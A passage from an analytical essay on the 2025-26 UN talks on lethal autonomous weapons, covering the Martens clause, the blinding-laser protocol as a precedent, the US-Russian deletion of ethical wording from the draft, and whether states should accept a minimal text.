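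Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) holds that the clause creates a legal obligation to take ethical concerns into account, and that autonomous weapons threaten both humanity and public conscience. This goes beyond the narrow reading but does not say that the clause bans the weapons. A government could meet the obligation by considering the concerns and still reject them.

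The International Court of Justice could have settled the matter in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Britain argued that the clause could not make a weapon illegal by itself. Russia argued that the clause was obsolete because later treaties had supplied the complete code that the delegates of 1899 were waiting for. The court rejected Russia's view and called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But it did not use the clause to declare nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. It left open, by the president's casting vote, whether a state might lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence. If the clause could not settle that question, an unwilling government is unlikely to give up a munition that searches for and attacks soldiers because of it.

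Public conscience is also hard to measure. In an Ipsos survey in 28 countries, conducted around the start of 2021 for the campaign against these weapons, 61 per cent of respondents opposed their use. But in 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more favourable when told that the weapons would protect American soldiers, or that other countries were developing them. Answers that change with the wording are weak evidence of what public conscience dictates. Government practice is weak evidence too, since the clause would add nothing if it only repeated what armies already do.

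The middle reading seems the most defensible because it gives the clause some effect without letting one delegation's conscience bind everyone else. In the truck case, it might support a strict view of what precautions were "feasible" for the officer, but it would not supply the missing ban.

### Blinding lasers as a precedent

Campaigners often point to blinding lasers as proof that ethical revulsion can produce a ban. Sweden and the ICRC began to press for one in the late 1980s, when several armies were developing lasers that could burn the retina at long range. The ICRC brought together eye doctors, psychiatrists, lawyers and soldiers to study how such injuries would affect people. American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that the weapons were lawful, and some officers thought it odd to forbid blinding someone they were allowed to kill. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding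 laser for sale. The Pentagon announced a policy against such weapons that September, and in October the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol banning them.

The protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes, but not lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they accidentally blind someone. States therefore knew what they were giving up and kept the lasers they needed most.

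This looks like an incompletely theorized agreement. Governments agreed that nobody should build the weapon, and they did not have to decide whether blinding a soldier already counted as unnecessary suffering under existing law, which the American lawyers had denied. But they considered a ban only because deliberate blinding was horrifying, and existing law, as those lawyers applied it, would have allowed the laser. The precedent therefore supports leaving moral theory out of the final text, but it counts against excluding moral objections from the talks.

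Autonomous weapons are a harder case. A blinding laser can be recognised by its design and effect, but an autonomous munition causes the same wounds as a guided one, and an army might turn one into the other with new software. Armies also expect autonomous weapons to give them a large advantage, and some are reportedly using them already.

A ban limited to weapons that target people would be closer to the precedent of the laser protocol, because it would also forbid a narrow class and leave armies free to use related weapons against missiles, ships and tanks. But armies that face large numbers of infantry may badly want the forbidden weapons, whereas no army seems to have wanted blinding lasers that much in 1995.

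### How the ethical wording disappeared

Clause III.7A of the December 2025 text, on the chain of command, included having a human assess the legal obligations, "as well as ensuring due regard for ethical considerations". It did not specify who should weigh the ethical considerations, which ones counted, or what an officer should do about them. An officer could probably have complied by thinking briefly about the people on the road.

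The text deliberately separates legal and ethical obligations. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that, at an online meeting on 28 January 2026, in den Bosch listed "detangling legal and ethical obligations" among the changes to this part of the text. Separating them makes sense because a commander who breaks a legal duty may face a court, and so needs to know which words state such duties. Some observers at the meeting asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people, which the text did not contain.

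In March, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). Many delegations called this too weak. Good faith concerns sincerity, so an officer who sincerely relied on a summary that omitted the refugees might satisfy it. Varella infers that the refusal is connected to the American government's quarrel with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI model in fully autonomous weapons. The delegation did not give this as a reason.

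The draft still contained the ethical reference on 1 September. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the session that day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to keep it. Docherty described the paragraph as enabling a human to assess both legal obligations and ethical considerations, which is slightly stronger than the December wording.

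The reference to ethics was gone by the early hours of 5 September, and Human Rights Watch lists it among the cuts in the final report. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements a week later mentioned law, control, risk and accountability but not ethics.

The fullest account of how this happened is a *Washington Post* story of 26 September, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) both summarise it. American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for about 15 hours on the last day, after officials had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten lawyers, nearly double the number in many others. The diplomats removed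 the clause on ethical considerations and the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable.

Human Rights Watch's reading of the final report supports the *Post* on both of these deletions. The *Post* also reported that the two delegations removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, but this is less clear. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts, and the December text required no such review of individual targets. The requirement would also have been odd in that text, which characterised the weapons by their ability to attack without a human intervening. The sources may have meant the human assessment of legal obligations in clause III.7A, or wording that delegations added during the summer.

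### What the United States and Russia objected to

Neither government has publicly explained the deletion of the ethical clause, and neither answered the *Post*'s questions. Their other statements suggest two explanations.

One argument for deleting the reference to ethical considerations is legal accuracy. On 3 September the American delegate told the experts that his main concern was that the text should state legal principles correctly and make clear when it was addressing something else. He described this as a technical exercise. The demand is reasonable, because a vague mixture of law and policy could mislead a court. But the December draft already placed ethical considerations under "should", in a list of measures, and a few words could have marked them as something other than law, so accuracy did not require deleting them.

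The other explanation is that the United States and Russia dislike international limits on their forces, whatever the justification. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the weapons offered big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025, objecting to the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of the technology.

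American diplomats worked to reach an agreement. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported that Washington formally approached at least six countries about the draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that the United States wanted consensus. It may have wanted a text that did not change its own policy.

If the second explanation is right, setting ethics aside helps less than its defenders hope. On 3 September, the chair had already removed a paragraph unrelated to moral theory, on the manufacture, acquisition and transfer of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it, and in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Even with ethics gone, the November conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Moral disagreement was evidently not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one.

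### Whether states agree on outcomes

Sunstein's approach works when people agree on what to do and disagree only about why. He also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Everyone in a country may accept a constitutional right to equality, for example, but disagree about which laws violate it. The UN wording on control mostly fits this second case. Russia and Austria can both accept that humans must exercise judgement and control, although Russia would let each state choose the form of control and Austria wants a treaty.

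Agreement on a general principle can still be valuable if somebody has the authority to apply it. A constitutional court, for example, gradually decides what equality requires. The CCW has no court, so each government applies the phrase to its own weapons.

States agree most about the extreme cases. They accept that nobody may deliberately attack civilians with an autonomous weapon, or use one whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. At the other extreme, few governments want to forbid ships from automatically shooting down incoming missiles. States can therefore reach agreement on these cases without sharing an ethical theory.

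The ICRC would forbid munitions that target soldiers on foot in all circumstances, while Russia sees no convincing case for any new prohibition. The ethical objection is one of the main reasons they disagree about the outcome, so a text that avoids ethics must also avoid this case. The September report does so by including no ban on targeting people. Nothing in it forbids the use of such a munition as long as that use complies with humanitarian law.

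A state can support a binding treaty without supporting this particular ban. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that support for a treaty rose from 76 states in September to 98 halfway through the November conference. Four military powers, China, Israel, Russia and the United States, declined to sign even a joint political declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

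### A minimum now and more later

Most critics of the text would accept a legal minimum despite their ethical objections and add the rest during negotiations. Docherty told the experts that a ban on targeting people "can wait for negotiations". The ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for a treaty but insisted that the treaty itself would need more. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to support the text as a basis and make only changes that strengthen it. The organisation Article 36 considers the ban critical for protecting civilians but thought its absence was unlikely to be resolved soon.

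Several governments took the same position on 3 September. Belgium's delegate said of the chair's draft that "the only way to build from here is up". In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Norway called it perhaps the only realistic landing zone and warned that it was "razor-thin". Chile described the text as a starting point. Switzerland had said that any further deletion could endanger the whole package, and Brazil had called further dilution untenable.

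All of these governments let the cuts through over the next day and a half. They may have been right to, since otherwise three years of work would have ended with nothing. But they accepted less than their minimum. When one side badly wants an agreement and the other can do without it, the second side sets the minimum. Varella reports that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

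The second half of the plan, adding more later, depends on governments that never promised to do so. Türkiye joined the consensus but said the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of the last evening. Chile accepted the same document with the opposite view of its purpose.

Earlier weapons treaties offer some reason for both hope and worry. The CCW's original 1980 rules on landmines were weak. States strengthened them in 1996, but many governments were still disappointed and negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW the next year. More than 160 states eventually joined the ban, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The weak rules evidently did not prevent a stronger one, and their failure may even have encouraged it. But in 2025, five European countries close to Russia decided to leave the ban.

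Agreeing to a minimum can do harm when it undercuts a stronger treaty. By 2011, many states had banned cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives, in a separate treaty. The United States and other large military powers then supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only the older models. About 50 states objected because the protocol might have made the newer models look legitimate, and the talks collapsed. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons for a weak text to undercut, so the case for accepting a minimum is better than it was for cluster bombs.

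A minimum that omits a ban could still cause trouble, because a government that used an autonomous weapon against people might argue that the experts discussed a ban and chose not to adopt one. That argument would grow stronger each year that armies used such weapons without protest. In den Bosch reasoned in a similar way on the last evening. To explain why a weapon's intended purpose does not affect whether it counts as autonomous, he recorded that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them.

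The final report's recommendations give some protection, since they ask states to endorse the elements without prejudice to future discussions. A more explicit sentence would give more by stating that the text does not decide whether weapons may select people as targets, and that nobody may treat its silence as permission. Türkiye and Russia might resist even that, but it would not require them to accept anyone's view of dignity. Martens's declaration similarly allowed delegates in 1899 to sign the rules they had agreed on without conceding that everything else was allowed.
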